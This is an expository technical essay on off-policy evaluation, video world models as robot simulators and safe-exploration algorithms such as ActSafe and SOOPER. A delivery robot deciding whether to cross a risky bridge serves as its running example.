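Before the robot's owners adopt a new policy, they want to know how much reward it will collect and how often it will do harm. Running the policy would tell them, but it could be dangerous if the robot has to cross a bridge that might collapse, or if the policy is a hospital's new rule for treating patients. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the answer from records of what other policies did. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes estimating the value of a single policy from picking the best of several candidates, which it describes as the common use in practice.

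The same methods can estimate the risk of harm. If the "reward" is 1 on the day a robot is lost and 0 on every other day, the expected return without discounting is the probability of losing the robot.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses only real outcomes and needs no model. It multiplies the return $G$ of each recorded episode by a weight and then takes the average:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

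An episode therefore counts for more if the target policy $\pi$ would have produced it more often than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ did. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel, and $w$ is exactly the ratio between the episode's two probabilities. Hence

$$E_{\pi_b}[wG] = \sum_\tau P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = E_\pi[G],$$

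where $\tau$ runs over all possible episodes. The estimate is unbiased, provided that the owners know the behaviour policy's probabilities and that it sometimes takes every action the target policy might take.

The weights can be enormous. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always goes left. Any episode with a right turn has a weight of zero. An episode with 20 left turns has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about one million. With 10,000 recorded episodes, there is a 99% chance that none of them contains only left turns, and the estimate is then zero. If one does, the estimate is about 105 times that episode's return. Even if every episode had the same return, reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 105 million episodes.

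Unbiased estimates of rare harms can also be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 robots each make one delivery, that each crosses the bridge with a probability of 0.5%, and that the chance of collapse $p$ is 0.05. Each crossing then has a weight of 200. In 78% of such datasets no robot is lost, so the estimated risk of crossing is zero. In most of the others one robot is lost, and the estimate is 20%. The average estimate over all datasets equals the true risk of 5%, but the owners have only one dataset.

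Step-wise importance sampling reduces variance by weighting each reward only by the choices up to that point, since later choices cannot affect it. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but introduces some bias.

### Occupancy ratios, fitted values and models

If the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future, an estimator doesn't have to weight whole sequences. It can weight each step by how much more often the target policy would visit that pair of state and action:

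$$V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{(s,a,r)\sim D}\left[\frac{\bar d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\bar d^{D}(s,a)}\; r\right].$$

In the coin example, if every step starts from the same state, a left turn now has a weight of 2 instead of contributing to a weight of one million. The ratio is hard to find because nobody has observed the target policy's occupancy. Methods of this kind use a balance condition: the discounted visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus $\gamma$ times the visits that arrive from other states. The records show which states lead where, so an algorithm can search for ratios that satisfy this condition. *DualDICE* (2019), an early example, does not require knowing the behaviour policy, but the data must cover every state-action pair that the target policy visits.

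Fitted Q-evaluation estimates values directly. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ on the records by repeatedly moving each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a').$$

This resembles Q-learning, except that it uses the next action the target policy would choose instead of the one with the highest estimate. If that action is missing from the data, nothing corrects its estimate, and the error spreads to every state that leads there. Standard guarantees also require that the network can represent the training targets in every round, a condition called Bellman completeness. Researchers are still trying to remove such conditions, as in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026).

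The owners can also fit a world model and run the target policy inside it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this method has relatively low variance and works well if the model is accurate enough. Otherwise, its estimates have the bias given by the simulation identity. Wei and colleagues describe an attempted correction that trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and uses its output to reweight the simulated rollouts. But these weights also multiply over time, so long rollouts again produce high variance.

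Jiang and Li's own estimator combines a value estimate with importance weights. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of each episode, the estimator computes

$$X_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\big(r_t + \gamma X_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The combined estimator starts with the value estimate and uses the records only to correct it. Suppose the recorded policy chose left or right by a coin toss, the untried policy always goes left, and left always gives a reward of 10, but the value estimate for left is 9. Ordinary importance sampling gives 20 for each recorded left turn and 0 for each right turn. The combined estimator gives $9 + 2 \times (10 - 9) = 11$ for a left turn and 9 for a right turn. Both methods average 10, but the standard deviation of the estimate from a single record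 falls from 10 to 1.

The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is right on average if either the weights or the value estimates are correct. Jiang and Li found it much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems, and proved that in some settings no unbiased estimator could have lower variance. However, the weights still multiply over long episodes, and a good value estimate only shrinks the errors that they multiply.

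The table shows the results of applying all five methods to the delivery robot's original records, which cover 1,000 consecutive days, begin with a road trip and include five safe crossings. The target policy always crosses, and its true value at $p = 0.05$ is 31.9.

| Method | What the records must cover | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Whole sequences of the target policy's choices | 0, or undefined if self-normalised |
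| Occupancy ratios | Every state-action pair that the target policy visits | 200 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The same pairs, unless the network generalises correctly | 200 |
| World model | The same pairs, unless the model generalises correctly | 200 |
| Doubly robust | Whole sequences, if the value estimate needs correcting | 200 |

Four methods agree on 200, but this is not independent confirmation. They all use the same five crossings, and none of those crossings failed.

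### The 2021 benchmark

Fu and colleagues built the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks. Each task came with recorded data and 10 to 96 policies of varying quality. The team ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value. They then scored the methods on absolute error, rank correlation (1 if the estimated order of the policies is correct and about 0 if it is unrelated to the truth), and the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimated value.

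The tasks formed two groups. In the easier group, the data came from agents in training, which had tried many things, and the candidate policies had learned from those same data. The harder group, based on D4RL, used data from sources such as random exploration, human operators and narrow experts. Its candidate policies had trained separately and were less likely to behave like the recorded ones.

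No method came close to perfect on any of the three measures. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the favourable group and 0.25 for the harder one. The groups also had different tasks, so coverage may not explain the whole drop. With favourable data, learned models and fitted Q-evaluation clearly beat the methods that estimate importance weights or occupancy ratios. With harder data, one version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better.

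The type of error also matters for safety. On some tasks, the best of the learned models gave every policy a similar value, so the user could at least see that its estimates did not distinguish between them. On other tasks, a version of fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated the value of poor policies. No method had a low absolute error in a maze task for a four-legged robot.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to importance sampling because the benchmark did not supply the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the team had to estimate them from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reports more accurate results for importance sampling and the doubly robust method. It adds that online shops and music services can often log these probabilities easily.

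These results are from 2021, and newer estimators exist. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) builds one from a diffusion model, and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) compares a model with five of the benchmark's methods using the same kinds of scores. Choosing an estimator and its settings without the true values remains a practical problem. Fu and colleagues tuned one of their methods on the true values from a simple task and kept those settings for the rest. Robot owners need an estimator because they lack the true values for their own robot, so they cannot tune on those values. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) attempts to solve this problem.

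### A hidden cause in the records

The bridge records mislead because they contain too few crossings. Records can also mislead when every action is common. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. On average, the outcomes are as follows:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 40 survive (60%) | 4 of 10 survive (40%) |
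| Mild | 9.5 of 10 survive (95%) | 36 of 40 survive (90%) |
| All patients | 33.5 of 50 survive (67%) | 40 of 50 survive (80%) |

Treatment helps both groups. But if the records leave out severity, a model can only learn the bottom row, in which the treated patients do worse. A planner using that model would treat no one and predict that 80% would survive, but only 65% would, because half of all patients are severe cases and do badly without treatment. If everyone were treated, 77.5% would survive.

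The usual checks would not expose the mistake. The model predicts that 73.5% of patients survive under the doctors' current policy, which is exactly right. Its predicted survival rates for the two options, 67% and 80%, would also match held-out records from the same hospital. Half of the patients received each option, so coverage looks excellent, and with data from a million more patients, the models in an ensemble would all give almost the same wrong answer. The Markov assumption fails here because the recorded state omits something that affects both the action and the outcome.

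Importance sampling can recover the truth if the hospital has logged the probability behind each decision. A severe patient had an 80% chance of treatment, so a treated one has a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. A mild patient had a 20% chance, for a weight of 5. The estimate for treating everyone is then

$$\frac{24 \times 1.25 + 9.5 \times 5}{100} = 77.5\%,$$

even though severity itself appears nowhere in the records. If analysts instead estimate the probabilities from those records, they will get 50% for everyone, a weight of 2, and the wrong answer of 67%. This favours logging probabilities whenever a program makes the decisions. Doctors do not produce such numbers, so the hospital would have to record severity or assign some treatments at random.

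The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose the bridge is safe in calm weather but has a 10% chance of collapse in wind, and half of all days are windy. A policy of always crossing then has an average risk of 0.05, as before. If a careful operator sent the robot across only on calm days, the records could contain 500 safe crossings, well over the 302 that would otherwise have justified using the bridge. Logged probabilities would not help, because the operator's probability of crossing on a windy day was zero.

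The same error can arise when a model chooses the actions itself. *Shaking the Foundations* (Pedro Ortega and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it and can therefore generate actions as well as observations. In the doctors' records, treatment is evidence of severity, since 80% of treated patients were severely ill. If a sequence model trained on those records chooses the treatment itself, its choice is not evidence about the patient. But if the model processes the choice like any other recorded item, its later predictions will be for a patient who is probably severely ill. Suppose the doctors had decided afresh each day with the same probabilities. After the model had chosen treatment twice, its predictions would correspond to a 94% chance of severe illness, when the real chance was still 50%.

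Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions. The model should update its estimate of the hidden cause when it observes a symptom, but not when it selects an action. For a patient whose severity is unknown, the prediction after treatment is then 77.5%. This method requires knowing which items were the model's own choices, and it also needs a model of how the hidden cause affects outcomes. The hospital's incomplete records are not enough to build that model.

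### Video models as test environments

Recent robotics research applies the world-model approach to camera images. A video world model takes the robot's actions as input and predicts what the robot's cameras would show. The policy uses the predicted images to choose another action, and the process repeats until a person or another program judges whether the robot has succeeded.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views from a robot's planned poses. They used it to compare eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than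 the real ones but correlated strongly with them. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object, and recreated those scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and a new target object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped explain some failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

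Independent studies report similar or higher correlations:

- Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, compared three policies on four real-robot tasks and obtained a correlation of 0.95. Two other video models scored 0.33 and 0.67 in the same test.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies in 90 matched sessions each and reports 0.983.
- *RoboScape* (2025) reports 0.953 for successive versions of one policy, with 100 runs each, but the reference was a conventional simulator and not a real robot.

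These high figures are encouraging, but some of the tests are easier than others. Versions of a policy saved at different stages of training can differ greatly in skill, which makes them easier to rank. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received each policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy never had to respond to the model's errors. The study also relied on GPT-5 to judge success from the generated videos.

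World models' errors often favour the policy being judged. In the ProWorld study, video models sometimes turned a missed grasp into a successful lift, probably because their training data contained few failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks and found that both of its world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality. It used only five real trials for each policy on each task, too few for precise estimates.

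A small average error can hide many wrong predictions. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested an earlier model, Ctrl-World, against a conventional simulator in 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, with ten episodes each. Ctrl-World overestimated the success rate by only 5.42 percentage points. But it predicted success in 26 episodes that failed, which made up nearly a quarter of its predicted successes. The average error implies that it also predicted failure in 13 episodes that succeeded.

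Some measures of video quality are much better guides to accuracy than others. For *GigaWorld-1* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues joined 324,000 short generated segments into complete episodes and had people compare them with real robot runs. People scored the episodes mainly on whether the predicted outcome was right, and partly on how realistic the video looked. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores, though some of that may reflect the credit given for realism. Models with more stable backgrounds tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.45. One reason is that a completely static video has a perfectly stable background but shows nothing the robot does. Several models also started well and then drifted over 40 seconds as objects changed identity or the viewpoint moved. The eight-second rollouts in the Gemini study would not have revealed such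 errors.

The evaluator may also fail in the same situations as the policy. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, say that an evaluator's evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test and on whether its simulations cover the relevant conditions. If a policy and a video model both learn from recordings in which nobody reaches across the table, the policy may fail to avoid a hand, and the video model may fail to predict what happens when the robot hits one.

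### Correct rankings and rare harms

A correct ranking may be enough for an engineer choosing which version of a policy to develop further. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, argues that rankings are useful even when predicted and real success rates do not match. But a ranking cannot show whether a policy is safe enough to run, because even the best candidate may be unacceptable. Suppose three policies injure someone in 4%, 2% and 1% of runs, and a simulator predicts exactly a tenth of each figure. The predictions rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, but all three policies would pass a 0.5% limit that their true rates exceed.

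ProWorld's results show how little correlation reveals about this kind of error. When the training data contained no simulated failures, the correlation was 0.93, but the fitted line predicted a success rate of about 18% for a policy that never succeeded in reality. Wang, Yan and colleagues were right to add failures, which reduced the prediction to about 11%, even though the correlation rose only to 0.95.

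The ranking also depends on what the test measures and for how long. Over one week at $p = 0.05$, always crossing the bridge earns 11.5 on average and taking the road earns 7, so an evaluator that ranked the two policies by a week's deliveries would correctly rank the bridge first. Over the robot's whole horizon, however, the road is worth more than three times as much as the bridge. Engineers therefore need to estimate harm separately from success, over a period long enough for the harm to occur.

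Estimating the rate of rare harms requires more data than any of these studies collected. If eighty real trials, one for each combination in the Gemini study, produced no injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. Generating more video does not provide the missing data. If the model assigns the bridge zero probability of collapse, a million imagined crossings will all succeed, which gives a very precise estimate of the success rate within the model but no evidence about the real bridge.

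Better statistics can help when the data include a few extreme outcomes. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of returns and derives the average from it. In 400 repeated trials with occasional extreme rewards, its estimates of the average always fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while those of a standard value-based method fell outside that range in a notable share of trials. But the estimated distribution will still omit extreme outcomes that never occur in the data.

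Video models may contain information about hazards that is missing from a robot's own records, because they were first trained on a huge range of other videos. Choromanski and colleagues used this to search for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes with hazards, such as a hand near a block or scissors on an open laptop, and running their strongest policy in them. In the simulator, the robot touched the person's hand when told to grab the block quickly, and closed the laptop on the scissors. Both behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with props.

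This is a good use of an imperfect simulator, because engineers can safely check a predicted accident before acting on it. When the simulator predicts no accident, that is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe. The paper gives examples but does not measure how many hazards the simulator missed. It also reports that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere. The search covers only hazards that a person or a program put in the scene.

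For the original bridge records, the owners should therefore ask for a range instead of a single estimate. Five safe crossings are still consistent with a $p$ of up to 45%, so the value of always crossing could be anywhere from 2.4 to 200. That range assumes the recorded crossings were typical. If an operator chose calm days for them, even 2.4 might be too high.

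## Exploring only where the model can show it is safe

A wide range of possible risks is less of an obstacle to an agent that can collect more data. The agent can keep every dynamics model that is consistent with its data, and take an action only if it meets the safety limit under all of them. Among the permitted actions, it favours those for which the models predict different outcomes. The results rule out some of the models, so the worst remaining one usually predicts less risk, and the agent can then take actions that were previously ruled out.

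This helps little at a bridge where the robot can observe only whether the deck holds. After five safe crossings, the worst consistent value of $p$ is 45%. A robot that may accept a risk of at most 1% therefore stays on the road, and because its road trips provide no evidence about the bridge, the value remains 45%. The method needs results that vary by degree and an assumption that relates the result of one action to the results of others.

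Suppose the robot can vary its load and measure how far the deck sags, and the bridge holds as long as the sag is at most 30 mm. The owners know that each extra kilogram adds at most 1 mm of sag, but they don't know that it actually adds 0.5 mm. The robot starts with a load of 20 kg and always tries the heaviest permitted load next.

| Load tried | Measured sag | Heaviest load now permitted |
|---|---|---|
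| 20 kg | 10 mm | 40 kg |
| 40 kg | 20 mm | 50 kg |
| 50 kg | 25 mm | 55 kg |
| 55 kg | 27.5 mm | 57.5 kg |

The permitted load approaches the true limit of 60 kg but never exceeds it. The robot can learn about heavy loads from lighter ones only because their chances of collapse are related.

### From safe settings to safe policies

Yanan Sui and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. SafeOpt searches for the best controller setting by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far, and tests only settings that its error band shows to be safe. Similar later methods have tuned real machines. But *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points out that keeping an explicit list of safe settings works only for controllers with a few parameters.

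In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn a model of their dynamics. They defined safety as stability, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must keep falling as the system returns to rest. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), this method needs a manual reset at every time step and has to divide the state space into a grid.

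ActSafe applies the same reasoning to whole policies. Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of policy $\pi$ under any model that is still consistent with the data after $n$ episodes. The set of permitted policies then grows by the rule

$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \{\pi : P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d \ \text{ for some } \pi' \in S_{n-1}\}.$$

Here $d$ is the cost budget, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ could cost than the permitted policy $\pi'$. $D$ serves the same purpose as the 1 mm per kilogram.

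ActSafe works in two stages. It first ignores the task and chooses whichever permitted policy would visit the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. As et al. prove that, under assumptions much like those discussed below, every episode meets the budget with high probability and the final policy is close to the best one that gradual expansion can reach. The number of episodes needed to find such a policy grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

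In simulated pendulum and cartpole tasks, a version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average model did incur costs, as did an explorer with no safety rule. However, ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either of them.

### SOOPER, step by step

With the two-stage design, a robot that has deliveries to make can perform arbitrarily badly during the first stage. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) to explore and do the task at the same time. It begins with a cautious fallback policy $\hat\pi$, which engineers can train in a simulator or on recorded data.

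SOOPER learns a model with two outputs for each state and action: a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. After $n$ episodes, the confidence set contains every model that has stayed inside the error bands so far:

$$\mathcal F_n = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n}\big\{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_i(s,a)| \le \beta_i\,\sigma_i(s,a) \text{ for all } s,a\big\}.$$

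The factor $\beta_i$ sets how wide the bands are. Since the set is an intersection, a model that drops out never comes back.

The agent next needs the highest cost that the fallback policy could incur under any model in the set. Finding the worst model exactly is intractable, so SOOPER uses the average model and adds a charge for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

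The sum starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\hat\pi$ afterwards. This resembles the penalty in MOPO, but here it raises the predicted cost instead of lowering the reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst case if

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost of a single step, $k$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the size of the environment's own randomness. The noise is in the denominator because a given model error is easier to hide in a noisy environment, where it changes the distribution of next states less.

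The formula can give very large values of $\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and $\bar C = 1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the predicted cost, although the true total cannot exceed 100. Wendl and colleagues tried different values of $\lambda$ on a cartpole task. Larger values consistently kept the agent within its limit with little loss of reward, while smaller values let it earn more reward.

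In the real environment, SOOPER checks each action before taking it. Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost that the agent has already incurred in this episode. It takes the action proposed by its learned policy $\pi_n$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The agent takes a proposed action only if the cost it has already incurred, plus the most it could incur by taking the action and then switching to the fallback policy, is within the budget. Otherwise it switches immediately, and in the proof the fallback policy stays in control until the episode ends. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. If taking the action and then switching would add at most 5, the total would be at most 9, so the agent goes ahead. If it has later incurred 5 and the next action could add up to 5.5, the total could reach 10.5, so it switches.

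The agent can therefore visit places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as it could still hand over control in time. It also gets more freedom as it learns, because lower uncertainty reduces $Q_n$ and delays the switch.

### Planning up to the switch

SOOPER trains $\pi_n$ on imagined rollouts in the learned model, where a violation does no harm. Each rollout ends where the real agent would switch to the fallback policy, and the planner adds a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from there. Suppose one route earns 30 before the switch and the fallback policy would earn another 40. A second route earns 80 without triggering the switch. Ignoring discounting, the planner prefers the second route because 80 is more than 70.

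This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which standard reinforcement learning methods can solve. To test whether the endings matter, Wendl and colleagues removed them. On the cartpole and a simulated race car, the agent then kept incurring high costs, since it could not learn from its imagined experience to avoid triggering the switch. With the endings in place, it relied on the fallback policy less and less.

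A bonus encourages exploration. The planner maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r_t + (w_1 + w_2)\,u_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the reward with the modified ending, $u_t$ is the size of the model's epistemic uncertainty at step $t$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the bonus for exploring and for enlarging the permitted set. The bonus has two parts because uncertainty can hide a better way to do the task, and it can also make a safe policy look too dangerous to permit. Uncertainty therefore attracts the agent in imagination and restrains it in reality. If the bonus is too small, the agent never enlarges the permitted set. If it is too large, the agent spends its time exploring and earns less in the short run.

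### The two theorems

Both of SOOPER's theorems make the same assumptions:

- The environment's noise is Gaussian, has a fixed variance and is independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change by at most a known factor when the state or action changes. (Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz continuous.)
- A known number $B$ limits the complexity of the dynamics, as measured by a kernel, a function that expresses how similar two situations are.
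- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model in the initial set $\mathcal F_0$, and from any state its true expected cost is no higher than the best policy's.
- The model is calibrated, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal F_n$ in every episode.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost of every episode is at most $d$. The other theorem is about performance. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of an episode, $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the budget, and $\bar\pi_n$ the behaviour of the agent in episode $n$, including any switch. The total regret over $N$ episodes then satisfies

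$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le O\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\right).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the most information about the dynamics that roughly $N\log N$ measurements could provide. If $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$, as it does for very smooth dynamics, the average regret per episode goes to zero. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one includes the reward the agent loses while exploring.

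The proof divides the regret into the loss from planning with an incomplete model and the loss from switching unnecessarily, which would affect even the best policy under the same switching rule. Both losses shrink as the model improves. The proof also requires the best policy to stay strictly below the budget. The closer that policy is to the budget, the more certain the agent has to be before it stops switching unnecessarily.

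### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies on altered versions of five simulated tasks, then let the agents learn on the original versions. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, a safe exploration method that also uses a fallback policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems that don't guarantee safety during learning. For each method, they recorded the final reward and the highest average cost at any point in training. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and on each task it matched or outperformed every other method that did so.

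SOOPER also worked when it started from a policy trained on a fixed dataset. The team collected 2 million transitions from PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task in Safety Gym, and used them to train a cautious policy with MOPO and an added cost constraint. When SOOPER continued learning from that policy, it got more reward than the other methods and stayed within the cost limit. In a cartpole task with small greyscale images as input, it again stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.

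The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Across five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout learning. In a variant, the team trained the fallback policy on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER improved on that policy too, without exceeding the cost limit.

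This is unusually good evidence for a safe exploration method, because most competing methods have no results from learning on a real machine. But the constraint allowed collisions, and a light touch used little of the budget because the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy. The reported costs are also averages over the five runs, so they don't show whether every run stayed within the limit. Even if every run did, the chance of a violation in the next one could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for five safe bridge crossings.

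### When the assumptions fail

If the true dynamics lie outside the confidence set, the outcome can be worse than any model in the set predicts. The agent then underestimates the harm an action can do and switches too late, or not at all. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 20% low, so a true sag of 10 mm appears as 8 mm. The robot tries 20 kg, 42 kg and 55 kg, and each result seems to justify the next step. It then tries 63 kg, which passes the safety test as the earlier loads did, and the bridge collapses.

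The practical version of SOOPER and the large-scale version of ActSafe both estimate uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble. The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong, as happened with the resampled bridge records. Wendl and colleagues report that their estimates were reliable in practice. This is encouraging for those tasks but does not establish the calibration that the theorem requires.

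The smoothness constants are even harder to check, because the evidence against them may lie just outside the permitted set. Suppose the deck sags by 0.5 mm per kilogram up to 45 kg, and by 3 mm per kilogram after that. The measurements at 20 kg and 40 kg are the same as before, so the robot tries 50 kg. The deck sags by 37.5 mm and the bridge collapses. If the owners had assumed 3 mm per kilogram from the start, the robot would have been safe, but its first step from 20 kg would have been to less than 27 kg, not to 40 kg. The limit $B$ on complexity involves the same trade-off, because it determines how wide the error bands have to be. Someone has to choose these numbers before the agent has seen the region where they matter, and a structure that fails suddenly may have no useful constant.

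The noise assumption seems to matter less in practice. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions scaled from −1 to 1. The disturbances were not Gaussian, and their effect on the state was not additive. SOOPER still stayed within its limits, even though its fallback policies had never encountered such disturbances.

The method works only if the fallback policy itself meets the budget. If that policy's true expected cost is 12 and the budget is 10, switching to it cannot keep the agent within the budget, however early the agent switches. Fallback policies usually come from simulators or recorded data, so their safety depends on how well those represent the real environment. A less serious failure occurs when the fallback policy meets the budget but has a higher expected cost than the best policy from some states. The agent then stays safe but may never reach the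 best policy, converging instead to the best one it can reach while keeping the option to switch.

Defining safety as a limit on expected cost permits rare disasters, as the comparison with scratches showed. There also seems to be a gap between SOOPER's switching rule and its safety theorem. Suppose a collapse costs 1, the budget is 0.1, and the robot knows that $p$ is exactly 0.05. The fallback policy takes the road, which costs nothing. On the first morning the robot has incurred no cost, and crossing once and then taking the road has an expected cost of 0.05, so it may cross. If the bridge holds, the same calculation lets it cross again the next morning. The rule switches the robot to the road only after the bridge has collapsed. The expected cost of always crossing is 0.84, more than eight times the budget.

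The proof gives a valid limit for an agent that switches at a step fixed in advance. But this robot switches only after an unlucky crossing, so the bad outcomes are concentrated on the occasions when it switches. The bridge's randomness is not Gaussian, but the same problem would arise for a robot driving near an edge if Gaussian gusts had a 5% chance of pushing it over at each step. Without randomness the gap disappears, because the predicted cost of an action then equals its actual cost.

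A stricter rule would also solve the problem in the bridge example. It would subtract the expected cost of each crossing from the budget in advance, whether or not the bridge then held, so the robot could cross only twice. SOOPER's experimental results do not depend on the proof, because they are based on the measured cost of whole episodes. But a low measured cost on those tasks is weaker than the general guarantee that the theorem appears to offer.

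Finally, SOOPER and ActSafe assume that the agent is reset after every episode. The budget is reset too, so the permitted harm grows with the number of episodes. With a budget of 0.1 collapses per episode, the owners could lose 20 robots over 200 episodes without exceeding the limit. A lost robot also cannot begin the next episode. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single trajectory without resets as an open problem for their method.

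### Exploring without resets

*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) already addresses that problem with a different method, under stricter assumptions. The method starts from a known safe set of states. Some controller must be able to keep the agent in this set indefinitely under every plausible model, and the agent must be able to move between any two states in the set. For the delivery robot, the set could be the depot and the roads around it.

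Whenever the agent plans, it looks for a policy that respects all the limits and ends in the safe set under every plausible model. The policy must also, under at least one plausible model, reach a state where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The agent may miss the state it was aiming for, because it is steering with a model that it doesn't fully trust. It learns something in either case. If it arrives, it takes a measurement where the model was uncertain. If it ends up far from the planned path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the records show where. To decide what counts as far, Prajapat and colleagues use the same arithmetic as for compounding errors. If each step can be off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the noise is at most $\eta$, the real and planned positions after $h$ steps can differ by at most

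$$(\varepsilon + \eta)\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}),$$

where $L$ is the factor by which the system can magnify an error in one step. A larger difference must come from at least one step where the model's error exceeded $\varepsilon$.

They prove that, with high probability, the agent respects its limits at all times, and that after a finite number of rounds it can no longer safely reach any informative place. By then, the agent can use every truly safe policy that leaves a chosen safety margin and is connected to its starting policies through other safe ones. The last condition excludes some good policies. Suppose the deck resonates dangerously with loads between 45 kg and 50 kg but would hold 55 kg. A robot that increases its load in small steps will never discover that 55 kg is safe.

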